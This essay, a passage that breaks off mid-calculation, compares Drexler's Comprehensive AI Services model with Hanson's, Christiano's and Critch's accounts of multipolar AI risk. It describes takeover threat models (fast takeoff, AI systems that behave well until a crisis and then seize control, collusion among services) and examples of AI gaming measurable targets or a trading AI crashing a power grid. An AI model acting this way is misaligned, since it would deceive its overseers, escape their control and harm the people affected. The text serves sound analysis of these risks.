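# Comprehensive AI Services compared with economic and multipolar scenarios of AI development

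## Four accounts of a world with many AI systems

In January 2019, K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is roughly an AI system that does one bounded job, such as translating a document. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services, some of which build new services, could do everything people expect of a single superhuman machine, without anyone having to build that machine.

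Three other writers also expect many AI systems to share the work. The economist Robin Hanson bases his view on how firms and innovations grow. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), worries about systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for human aims. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, worries about economic and military processes that could continue toward disaster regardless of which systems take part. Drexler and Hanson think a world of many systems is less dangerous than one dominated by a single machine, while Christiano and Critch describe how humans could still lose control of such a world or die out. Governments have begun to fund work on the subject. Australia's industry department, for example, funded *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which follows up an earlier report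 on how to analyze the risks.

### The older picture: one system takes over

The background to all four accounts is an older scenario in which one AI system improves itself quickly and then takes control of the world. This scenario goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than any human at intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

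Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this into an argument about rates of growth. His 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares two bond investors. One holds a fixed sum and spends the interest, so the total interest collected grows linearly, y = mt. The other reinvests the interest, so the investment compounds according to dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is like the second investor, because its improvements can lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out, when improvements stopped leading to more, or to "go FOOM". He thought a middle course at a speed humans could follow was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

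One reader objected under the post that m can take any value, and that nothing in the equation marks a border between fast and slow. The objection is sound as far as the equation goes. With a small m, compound growth looks like an ordinary economy. So the case for a sudden takeoff has to rest on evidence about the returns themselves, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posed exactly that as the open problem. He borrowed a number from reactor physics, k, the average count of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to, and used it as a metaphor for three cases:

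- With k below one, each round of improvement buys less than the last, and progress fizzles out.
- With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, since no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account.
- With k far above one, the first system to get lasting returns rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. It then learns enough biology to order custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build its own molecular factories.

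Yudkowsky thought the third case could end well or badly, depending on whether the AI's programmers had managed to give it good goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula for the rate of change in intelligence, which is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a fast takeoff is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that a superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that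 nobody could stop it. If the leading project goes from ordinary to far beyond human in a few days, the runner-up has no time to catch up, even if it started only weeks behind.

In a 2025 retrospective, Steven Byrnes describes the typical scenario from a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, in a world that has not prepared for it.

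This scenario combines the claims that progress will be sudden, that it will happen inside one system, and that this system will have far-reaching goals of its own. The four authors respond to it differently. Hanson doubts that progress will be sudden or confined to one system. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts it, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. This is gradual only in a relative sense, since Hanson has also predicted that an economy of thinking machines would double in size every month to every year. Drexler accepts that progress could be explosively fast and disputes only that it needs a self-modifying agent at its center. Christiano thinks failure probably won't look like a sudden takeover, but he expects something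 closer to one if progress is fast enough. Critch sets the single-system scenario aside as outside his subject, without arguing against it.

### The four texts, 2019 to 2021

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, collected documents that he had shared with AI safety researchers between December 2016 and November 2018. His main claim is that AI comes from research and development, which is a set of tasks. If AI can eventually take over all human tasks, it can take over those too. AI progress then accelerates itself across many tools and teams, without any system rewriting itself, and general intelligence becomes a property of the services as a whole. Drexler summarized this in slides for a workshop talk on 3 January 2019, using AGI's "G" for "general" in artificial general intelligence: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Goal-pursuing agents remain possible in his model,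 as one product of the services. He also listed dangers, including that the services could help bad actors and make hazardous agents easier to build. The model is part forecast and part advice, so a criticism of one part may not apply to the other.

Hanson (2019) responded to Drexler on 14 February 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. The bibliography in *Comprehensive AI services*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, lists three earlier responses, by Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Peter McCluskey, all from January. Hanson saw Drexler as an ally with a different argument. Hanson had argued against a sudden takeover on the grounds that innovation rarely comes in big lumps. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him that year, described progress in this view as more "a slow and steady trickle" than a few big improvements. Drexler's argument concerned how many tasks one system must handle for the work to be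 efficient. The January critics suspected that the number might be very large. This reminded Hanson of Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would fall to one monopolist and the monopolists would then merge. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect this of unregulated firms, and he saw little reason to assume that the economics of AI would be different.

*What failure looks like*, which Christiano posted on 17 March 2019, has two parts, which he presents as the most important problems if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. In the first, machine learning makes society far better at meeting targets it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while people become less able to get what they actually care about. In the second, AI systems that tend to expand their own influence behave well as long as doing so benefits them, and then many of them stop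 at once during a crisis. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that this account leaves readers imagining a future without robot armies. He pointed out that any effective army would be robotic by then, and that badly aligned systems could take over by force. Christiano's scenario can end as violently as the older one, and differs mostly in how it gets there.

The last of the four accounts, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), came two years later, on 31 March 2021. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In most of them, automated companies trade with one another ever faster until they have used up what humans need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. He varies who automates what, and in which order, but the ending stays the same. He calls a process that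 continues regardless of which agents perform its steps a RAAP. He argues that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would not stop such a process, and might be harder than changing the structure around it.

Only Hanson was reviewing Drexler. Christiano's post never mentions Drexler, and Critch leaves him out of a long list of earlier thinking along similar lines. Comparing the four is therefore partly a reconstruction, because it asks what Christiano's and Critch's arguments would mean for a world of services, a question neither of them posed in those terms. But one reader did connect Critch's post to Drexler, writing in a review that its central insight, that the danger does not require an agent bent on taking over, was already in Drexler's work, which the reader called "completely unreadable". Another replied that most of the problem is about agency and that the post draws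 attention away from it. This disagreement about agency recurs through most of the comparison.

### Terms that need care

A *unipolar* scenario has one dominant power or AI system, while a *multipolar* scenario has several that trade, compete or fight. Many people think multipolar scenarios tend to be safer, a view found, for instance, in *The polarity problem*, a draft paper about power-seeking AI. Critch's stories directly challenge this view. A world with many AI systems can also be unipolar. Drexler held that his model fits both strong and weak centralization, so a single company or state might own every service, even if there were millions of them.

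Takeoff speed is another separate matter. Critch draws a grid with slow and fast takeoffs down one side and unipolar and multipolar across the top, and he writes stories for both multipolar cells. Authors use the speed labels differently. In Critch's "fast" economic story, self-copying factories start to cover the Earth more than a year after the release of some bargaining software, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Christiano says he would be scared even with several years to respond.

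*Intent alignment* means that an AI system is trying to do what its principal (the party it is meant to act for) wants. An intent-aligned system can still be incompetent or serve a principal with terrible aims. When another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested more ways AI could go wrong, Christiano classed several of them as separate problems. One was that groups of humans might settle space with the help of their AIs and each build a utopia that is actually dreadful. Critch's worry also lies largely outside intent alignment, since every firm in an economy could have obedient software and still face pressure to cut humans out.

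The word *agent* causes the most trouble because two literatures use it differently. In discussions of AI risk, an agent is a system that pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions, and the fear is that its goals conflict with ours. In economics, an agent is anyone hired to act for someone else, such as a lawyer or a plumber, and the usual worry is that the client cannot see everything the agent does. A paid translation service is an agent in the economic sense but may not be one in the AI-risk sense. Drexler uses the AI-risk sense when he says that agents are optional, so his claim does not resolve the economist's problem. Critch chose not to call his processes agents because he thought the term would add more confusion than it was worth.

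### An example: a city's hospitals

Suppose a city runs its hospitals with several dozen AI services from several suppliers. Some read scans and propose diagnoses. Others order drugs and equipment, schedule staff, or bill for treatments. A board of human directors approves the budget. No general-purpose hospital AI exists, but together the services do most of what doctors' offices and administrators used to do. When the board wants something new, another service builds it.

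None of the four wrote about such a hospital, but their texts suggest what each would examine first. Drexler would check that every service has a bounded task and that the board makes the large decisions by choosing among options the services present. Hanson would ask whether diagnosis, purchasing, staffing and billing are cheaper to buy separately or so interdependent that one supplier's system will end up doing them all. Christiano would ask how the hospital scores each service, and whether waiting times are falling because doctors see patients sooner or because the rostering service is keeping patients off the list. Critch would look at hospitals in neighboring cities that have already dropped the human sign-off, and ask how long this board can keep it.

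## What an AI service is and what the services model claims

Each of the hospital's systems counts as a service because its job has limits. Drexler describes a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He adds that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

These bounds don't restrict what the system knows. Drexler's standard example is a translator that understands history, chemistry and human motives better than any person, because all of that helps it translate books. Such a system would be superintelligent, but it would only turn one text into another.

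The limit on resources matters as much as the narrowness of the task. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, noted in a conversation around 1990 that a narrow goal can require enormous resources. A machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later generalized the point under the name *instrumental convergence*. Staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable usually help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Drexler accepts this for goals that reach into the indefinite future. But if developers score an AI translator on one text at a time and penalize it for the computing power it uses, seeking more computing power would only lower its score.

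### Three test cases

A translation program is an easy example of an AI service because it takes in a sentence, returns a translation, and can delete both before the next sentence arrives.

A coding agent that works for two days to repair a company's payment software is harder to classify. It plans, runs tests and revises its plan when they fail, so it is an agent in the AI-risk sense. It can still count as a service. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that many services are agents, starting with self-driving cars, and that they can pursue "bounded tasks with bounded goals". The coding agent has a product to deliver and a deadline, but its resource limit depends on how the company sets it up. If it can rent more machines on the company's account, or start programs that keep running after the deadline, then only its instructions are bounded. Two days is also long enough for extra computing power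 or wider access to help with the repair, so the reason for trusting the translator is weaker here. The definition of a service therefore has to cover what the system can use as well as what it was asked to do.

A trading system told to earn money indefinitely fails on all three counts, because no sum completes the task, no date ends it, and more capital always helps. Drexler describes a very similar system as an example of danger. It learns by trial and error, can read and write on the internet, and tries to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. If it had bet on falling prices, it could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

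The owner could turn the trader into a service by giving it a fixed sum, a list of permitted markets and an order to sell everything by Friday. But limits on a single task do not determine what a long series of tasks will do. If the owner renews the order every Monday, and each week's version learns from the profits of the last, the trading has no end and favors whatever earns the most.

### How AI could improve AI without improving itself

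The services that build new ones for the hospital's board would interpret each request, ask the board what it meant, design and test a system, and watch how it performed. Drexler calls this the service of developing new services, and it is what makes his model general. Broken into steps, his argument that AI could take over such work, up to and including AI research itself, runs as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
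2. Research and development consists of tasks, such as writing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
3. AI will eventually be able to automate any task that humans do, including these.
4. AI can therefore speed up the work that produces better AI, which can speed it up again. The technology improves recursively, although no system has to improve itself.

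Hardly anyone would dispute the first step. The third is a hypothesis, and Drexler presents it as one. He can fairly assume it when arguing with people who expect superintelligence, because readers who reject the hypothesis have little reason to expect superintelligence at all. He also had some early evidence. By 2018, researchers had used machine learning to design neural networks that outperformed human designs. In a talk that year, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, telling him that choosing the settings for training runs would need human judgment. DeepMind then published a method that chose them better than people did. Still, in 2019 he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

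The argument depends mostly on the second step. Drexler describes the tasks as loosely coupled, meaning that one team or tool can do its part without understanding the whole. If good research required a single system that could consider the entire problem at once, the work would still consist of tasks, but splitting them among services would work poorly.

The argument shows that recursive improvement is possible without a self-modifying agent, but it leaves open whether such an agent might improve faster. Drexler makes two further arguments on that point. The first is that a self-improving agent would need all the same research abilities, plus the means to integrate them, since "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". The second is that a system would learn to build AI before it learned enough about the world to plan a takeover, so developers could use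 its skill to speed up their ordinary research before then. This second argument depends on developers recognizing what the system can do and having time to use it.

### Learning and competence

In chapter 2, Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence mix up the ability to learn with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she already knows how to solve hard problems. Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence by competence, as the capacity to outperform humans, but readers tend to assume that such a competent system must also learn and change as it acts.

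Even humans can perform a task without learning from it. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, she could still solve the problem in front of her. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They train a system, freeze it and release it, and the released version can work without learning anything. Reinforcement learning trains systems by scoring their attempts, and these scores, called rewards, play no part once a system is in use. Developers can also pool the experience of a million cars, train one better driving system on it, and test that system before releasing it.

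This matters for safety because a frozen system is the same one that its developers tested. But developers can give up this separation, and long tasks give them a reason to. Our coding agent may have frozen software but still keep notes, so what it writes on the first day can change how it acts on the second. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler accepts that complex tasks will make lasting memory and accumulated skill valuable, but he denies that these require a lasting self that wants to go on existing.

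### Why many services need not act as one agent

Chapter 6 answers a worry that a large enough collection of AI systems would amount to one powerful agent. The worry draws on a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), then the agent behaves as if it had given every outcome x a number u(x), called a utility, and always picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x. People reasoned that if rational systems maximize utility, a group of them should too.

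Drexler replies that the theorem requires very little. A system that never acts satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once, because a single action can't be inconsistent. The utility function can also concern something as small as the quality of one translation. The theorem also doesn't extend from individuals to groups, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents can together produce results they all dislike.

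In a standard example from game theory, two suppliers' systems each decide whether to share data about drug shortages. If both share, each supplier gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains 0 and the other gains 5. Each system does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each supplier gains 1 instead of 3. A single agent that cared about both suppliers would never choose this. Drexler sees such conflict as useful to the client, who can set one system to propose a plan and another to find fault with it.

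The claim in the chapter's title, that a system of services "is not equivalent to a utility maximizing agent", is stronger than what the argument shows. Groups of rational systems need not act as one agent, but some might. For example, a thousand copies of one program with a shared goal and a way to communicate would come close. Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into a unified agent, and that one might emerge by accident, as powerful animals evolved from simpler ones. He argues separately that designers can prevent systems from colluding.

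Drexler concedes in chapter 19 that an economy of AI services would tend as a whole to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its technology, as the global economy already does. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow toward light, and warns against treating them as the plans of a single will. The concession brings him closer to Critch, whose stories depend on the tendencies but not on such a will.

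### What a unified agent would add

In chapter 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler disputes the view that AGI agents would be too useful to forgo. He uses the term "AGI agent" for a single system with general abilities that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He argues that people want specific results from AI, such as a self-driving car, a spacecraft design or a mathematical proof, and that military and commercial rivals compete for results of this kind. In his view, no single result requires every ability, and the capacity to build new services covers requests that nobody has thought of yet. His argument about research is meant to answer a different claim, that AGI agents are unavoidable because any self-improving AI would become one.

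He adds that services are easier to check. Engineers can test a vision component by itself, ask rival systems for designs and have others look for flaws in those designs. They would have fewer points to check in a single agent that does everything internally.

This claim is about practical benefits. Drexler thinks people will probably still build such agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to realize the dream of AGI. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The comparison holds only if services can match an agent's performance at a similar cost, and critics who expect integrated systems to work better deny that they can.

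### Forecast and advice

In chapter 4, Drexler separates a descriptive claim from a prescriptive one. The descriptive claim is that AI advances through increasingly automated research, reaches users as systems that perform particular tasks, and can continue in this way up to superintelligence. The prescriptive claim is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern to avoid the risks of a self-modifying agent. He considers it fortunate that the two agree, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that does not slow them down.

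If a laboratory made most of its money from one general-purpose agent, that would count against the forecast, but it would not show that selling the agent was wise. The advice also matters most where the forecast is least reliable. Developers who would build bounded services anyway do not need the advice, and those with a strong reason to build something else cannot be persuaded by being told that services are the natural path.

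### The risks Drexler concedes

In Chapter 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler describes the dangers of a world of services, which he never claimed would be safe by default. Services could help bad actors and builders of hazardous agents, and some would do damage while working exactly as intended. "One person's service may be another person's threat", Drexler writes, whether to a business, a job, someone's privacy or a country's military security.

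He also expected trouble from products that people enjoy but that harm them. AI was already making games more addictive and messages more appealing, whether or not the messages were true. Elsewhere in the report he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained in part to give emotional support and to keep conversations going as long as possible. A chatbot could stay within its budget, end every session on time and still leave its users worse off. The three bounds protect better against a system that grabs resources than against a task that is itself harmful.

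Interacting services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler calls for research on how to build stable, transparent systems and on the conditions under which agent-like behavior appears. He does not offer a test for when a collection of services has become agent-like, and such a test would be hard to devise if there is no sharp boundary.

### World stability and centralization

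Two late chapters deal with the balance of power. The first is chapter 32, "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability", where *unaligned* means not sharing human values. Drexler assumes that very capable services arrive before very capable agents, which gives defenders time to prepare for a hostile superintelligence. They would have AI systems attack and defend in simulations that favored the attacker, and add to the defender's resources until the defenses held by a wide margin. Then they would deploy those defenses, monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they distrusted, and intervene when necessary.

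He calls this an abstract sketch and says it raises more questions than he can explore. The largest question is who would run the system. It requires worldwide surveillance and enforcement, which states would be reluctant to accept from a rival.

Chapter 34, "R&D automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralization", adds to the difficulty. If the best research tools belong to one company or state and improve quickly, its lead could widen until it holds most of the strong capabilities. The decisive lead that Bostrom feared a machine might gain could then belong to the people who own the services. Drexler sees possible advantages both in centralization and in its absence. Central control would be easier with one leader, while several groups with complementary abilities would depend on one another and could check one another's work.

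### The restatement: intelligence as a resource

Drexler has since moved to RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and has spent two years restating his view in online essays. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, sums them up in the phrase "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, a newsletter on AI research, presented this as a turn away from singular systems and toward an ecology. The phrase is vague on its own, but Drexler gives it content by describing how people could divide up a large undertaking:

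- **Plans:** several AI systems propose competing plans and criticize each other's.
- **Choices:** humans choose among the plans, while AI advisers point out problems and trade-offs.
- **Execution:** specialized systems carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a fixed budget and limited authority.
- **Review:** other systems assess the results, and people revise the plan.

Suppose the hospital board wants to halve the wait for surgery. One planning system might suggest opening the operating rooms on Saturdays, another might suggest sending simple cases to a clinic, and a third might warn that the clinic lacks anesthetists. The board chooses Saturday surgery. A scheduling service then gets the authority only to fill those shifts, and another system reports after three months whether patients are waiting less. No system both sets the hospital's goals and controls the means of achieving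 them. Drexler calls this pattern a Structured Agency Architecture and says it reduces risk but does not eliminate it.

Drexler also explains in the essays why he does not expect AI to want power by default. Evolution kept only the organisms that survived and reproduced, so the drive to survive underlies everything else in them. AI developers keep whatever performs well on tasks, and they do not train a system to ensure its own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, and so he worries most about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people, at the expense of their judgment and independence. He acknowledges that language models learn from human writing, where people seek power and try to stay alive, and that the models can act out what they have learned. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than a built-in drive would be.

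Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. Anyone who says that capable AI must become a dangerous agent has to show it for every possible design, while he only has to show that some designs avoid it. This is correct about what is possible, but how safe the world will be depends on which designs people use, and the existence of a safe one does not stop anybody from building another kind. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the essays, says they are meant to show readers what they could build, and are not quite a prediction or a prescription. The guide also lists questions on which Drexler says little, including what happens when people want agents.

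### Customers who want an open-ended agent

The most obvious reason to want an agent is to make money. One commenter objected to Drexler that an agent that earns money for its owner in a completely open-ended way, with little or no supervision, would be enormously valuable. The commenter wrote that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but that this doesn't help an individual who just wants more dollars in the bank.

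This is a good objection to chapter 12, whose examples are all tasks with an end, such as designing a spacecraft. Making money has no set end. The owner of the trading system could instead hire planning services and choose among their proposals every month, but the agent was supposed to spare the owner that supervision. Some of the agent's profits might also come at other traders' expense, so it could make its owner a lot of money without adding anything to the economy as a whole.

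Drexler has answered only part of this. In 2019 he wrote that people might well build money-maximizers and that these presented "particularly difficult problems". In 2026 he listed profit maximization by AI or corporations among the dangers that come from particular conditions and design choices, which developers and governments can address through training, system design and regulation. This answers the claim that intelligence itself produces such agents, but it does not address a customer who makes the dangerous design choice on purpose.

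Banning open-ended agents would not remove open-ended goals. Drexler observes that human organizations would naturally use AI services to pursue resources and power "hotly". A trading firm could buy only bounded services, each with a budget and a deadline, and still try to make as much money as possible for as long as it exists.

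## What lumpiness means for innovation and for tasks

Whether that trading firm buys bounded services or one large system will depend mostly on which works better for the money. Hanson discusses this in terms of *lumpiness*, which he applies to both innovation and tasks. Innovation is lumpy if a few large advances, each held by one party, make up most of the progress. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do many of them more efficiently than several systems could. When Drexler's report came out, Hanson had already been arguing about how lumpy innovation is for more than ten years.

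### Why one project rarely gets far ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the blog posts of late 2008 in which the two argued over a sudden takeover. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering UberTool, a company that makes tools that help it make better tools. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, he wrote, but these periods of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

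The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand people in San Francisco their first computer mouse, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which "usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users".

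In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave two kinds of evidence that innovation in general works this way. The first is that the best locomotive in service has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. The second is that the most cited papers collect only a modest share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every academic field.

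The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson granted that fields might differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations fail to show. Even mathematics, where a few results seem to matter enormously, has the usual distribution of citations. If the distribution is the same in every field, it can't show whether AI is an ordinary one. The locomotives are better evidence, though they are only one technology. The research group AI Impacts has looked at a wider range. Its *Locality of AI Transition* describes large jumps as extremely rare across all technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to have one, though it notes that the question is controversial.

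Hanson's case also depends on sharing, because a leader could still pull far ahead through small steps if it kept all of them to itself. In one of the 2008 posts he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks, shared technical standards and trade all narrow the gap. Trade does so because a firm that buys parts from others passes on some of its gains to them. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, but far more competitors survived the arrival of farming and industry. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

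The argument is that AI will improve through many small advances, made by people in many places and mostly copied by rivals. If so, a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could not innovate faster than everyone else combined. Hanson said in the 2019 interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long. But the argument doesn't imply slow progress, because progress can be very fast and still come in small steps that many competitors share.

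### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. He cared most about *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its own design. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with computer chips, which had been improving at a steady exponential rate for decades. He found it absurd to think that each generation would still have arrived on the same date if, for the last fifty years, the researchers designing the chips had themselves been running on the latest chips.

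Hanson answered that feedback of this sort is ordinary. Better transportation lets firms serve larger markets, larger markets allow more specialized industries, and some of those industries make better transportation. Economies have many such loops, but they rarely cause explosive growth. He compared Yudkowsky to an entrepreneur who forecasts either slow growth or billions in profit. The entrepreneur concludes that the venture is a great investment even if the billions have only a 0.1% chance, though very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

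Yudkowsky replied that some had, since otherwise Microsoft and Google would not exist. He added that companies slow down for reasons that would not plausibly apply inside a single mind, such as poor incentives, the difficulty of running a large organization, regulation and taxes. Hanson gave a cause of diminishing returns that would apply even inside a single mind: people, or machines, make the easy improvements first.

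Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly over method. Hanson wanted to rely on economic models that hundreds of researchers had tested against data, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody had tested them on researchers who think faster than humans. Hanson's 1998 model of growth with machine workers made their labor cheaper over time but did not account for the possibility that they might be faster. Yudkowsky thought the difference was important because a hundred times as many researchers achieve much less than the same researchers working for a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately.

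Yudkowsky makes the stronger case in that exchange, but the exchange is mostly about how fast AI will improve. Faster research gives one project a decisive lead only if its rivals don't speed up as much soon afterward. Calling the improvement *recursive* doesn't show that one project will get such a lead either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

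Human evolution is a harder case for Hanson. Yudkowsky noted that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, yet humans can do vastly more. Hanson's explanation, in the interview with AI Impacts, is that our ancestors became somewhat better at watching others, imitating them and controlling their own movements and sounds. Past a threshold, these improvements let each generation build on what the last had learned. Hanson uses this account to deny that intelligence has a simple secret that one team might discover. But if the account is right, a few modest improvements were enough to give one species control of the planet.

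Farmers' neighbors could take up farming, but chimpanzees could not copy what humans had gained. In 2008, Hanson wrote that he expected future jumps in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees. A laboratory whose engineers change jobs and whose customers can study its products looks much more like the farmers, though it would look less like them if it kept its best system secret and used it only for its own research. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* points out that a takeover does not strictly require a jump, but describes a takeover without one as less likely.

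### How the two kinds of lumpiness come apart

Drexler's case for safety depends on tasks not being lumpy, since only then can each system keep to a narrow job. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson notes that Drexler and the critics seem to agree that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one. If the efficient size for a service is larger, more of the work happens inside it, where it is harder to see and control.

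Even if innovation is not lumpy, a few very large systems could end up doing most of the work. This could happen if five companies copied one another's methods, with none ever more than a few months ahead, and each found that a single model trained on everything was cheaper than a thousand specialized ones. Hanson described something close to this in his 2022 *Foom Update*. He wrote that the newest AI systems performed well on an impressively wide range of tasks and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took the small gap between them as weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead. But the wide range of tasks each system could perform fits less well with Drexler's emphasis on specialized services.

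The opposite case is a sudden advance that yields a narrow tool. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a fair example. One team made a big advance, but the resulting program could only play Go. Hanson told AI Impacts he was happy to call it a lump, although he thought computer science had produced comparable ones over the previous seventy years. A narrow tool can still be dangerous if it breaks codes or designs viruses.

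So the services model could fail even if Hanson were entirely right about innovation. The two questions do affect each other, though. Hanson argues that most tools are specific, in industry as in schools, and that if each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small. Conversely, if one system performs thousands of tasks, a single improvement can raise performance on all of them, and a company that owns such a system gains more from each discovery.

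### Make or buy

Hanson approaches task lumpiness through the economics of firms, where the problem is usually called "make versus buy". A car company can make its own tires or buy them, and the more it makes, the larger it gets. Hanson says that firms do better to make what they must coordinate tightly with their main decisions, or what is hard to cover in a useful contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

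The theory behind this began with Ronald Coase, who asked in a 1937 article, *The Nature of the Firm*, why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well that everyone could work as an independent contractor. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find suppliers, learn their prices, negotiate a contract and enforce it. Inside a firm, a manager can tell someone to do the job. But managing has costs too, and these rise as the firm grows and its managers have more to keep track of. A firm should therefore expand until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the market.

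Oliver Williamson, writing from the 1970s on, explained why some contracts are much more expensive than others. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and this matters most when one side has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. Suppose a supplier spends a year adapting a diagnostic system to one hospital's unusual scanners. The hospital can then demand a lower price, because no other customer wants the adapted system. The supplier could also raise the price, because the hospital now depends on it. Both sides can foresee this, so the supplier may refuse to adapt the system unless the hospital buys the whole company.

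Hanson bases his answer to Marx and Engels on these principles. Firms also grow for reasons that have little to do with productive efficiency, such as market power, patents and the fixed cost of complying with regulations. He would like governments to weaken several of these.

The comparison between firms and AI systems has a long history in Drexler's work. Hanson traces the services model to Drexler's 1988 work with the computer scientist Mark Miller on programs made of small modules that own resources and provide services to one another. But firms and AI systems are different kinds of unit, since a company can own many separate services or rent the same model as many other companies. Economists' evidence is about who owns what, while Drexler's claim is about how much work a single piece of software should do.

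Yudkowsky's remark about single minds raises a further difficulty. Coase attributes much of the limit on firms to the limited attention of human managers, and Williamson attributes it to conflict between people who want different things. A large AI system may have neither problem, in which case joining tasks could cost much less than the history of firms suggests. But AI could also make contracts cheaper to write and check, which would favor splitting tasks, so the net effect is hard to guess.

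### An illustration with numbers

The trade-off fits into a few lines of arithmetic. The figures here are invented. Take two of the hospital's tasks, scheduling operations and ordering supplies for them, and suppose that separate systems for the two cost 160 thousand dollars a month in all, before anyone connects them. Connecting them costs t, which covers passing information back and forth and sorting out misunderstandings. A single system would not need the connection, and it would save a further amount s because both tasks draw on the same knowledge of surgery. But it would be more complex and harder to test and control, which adds a cost g. The monthly bills are:

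- Two systems: 160 + t
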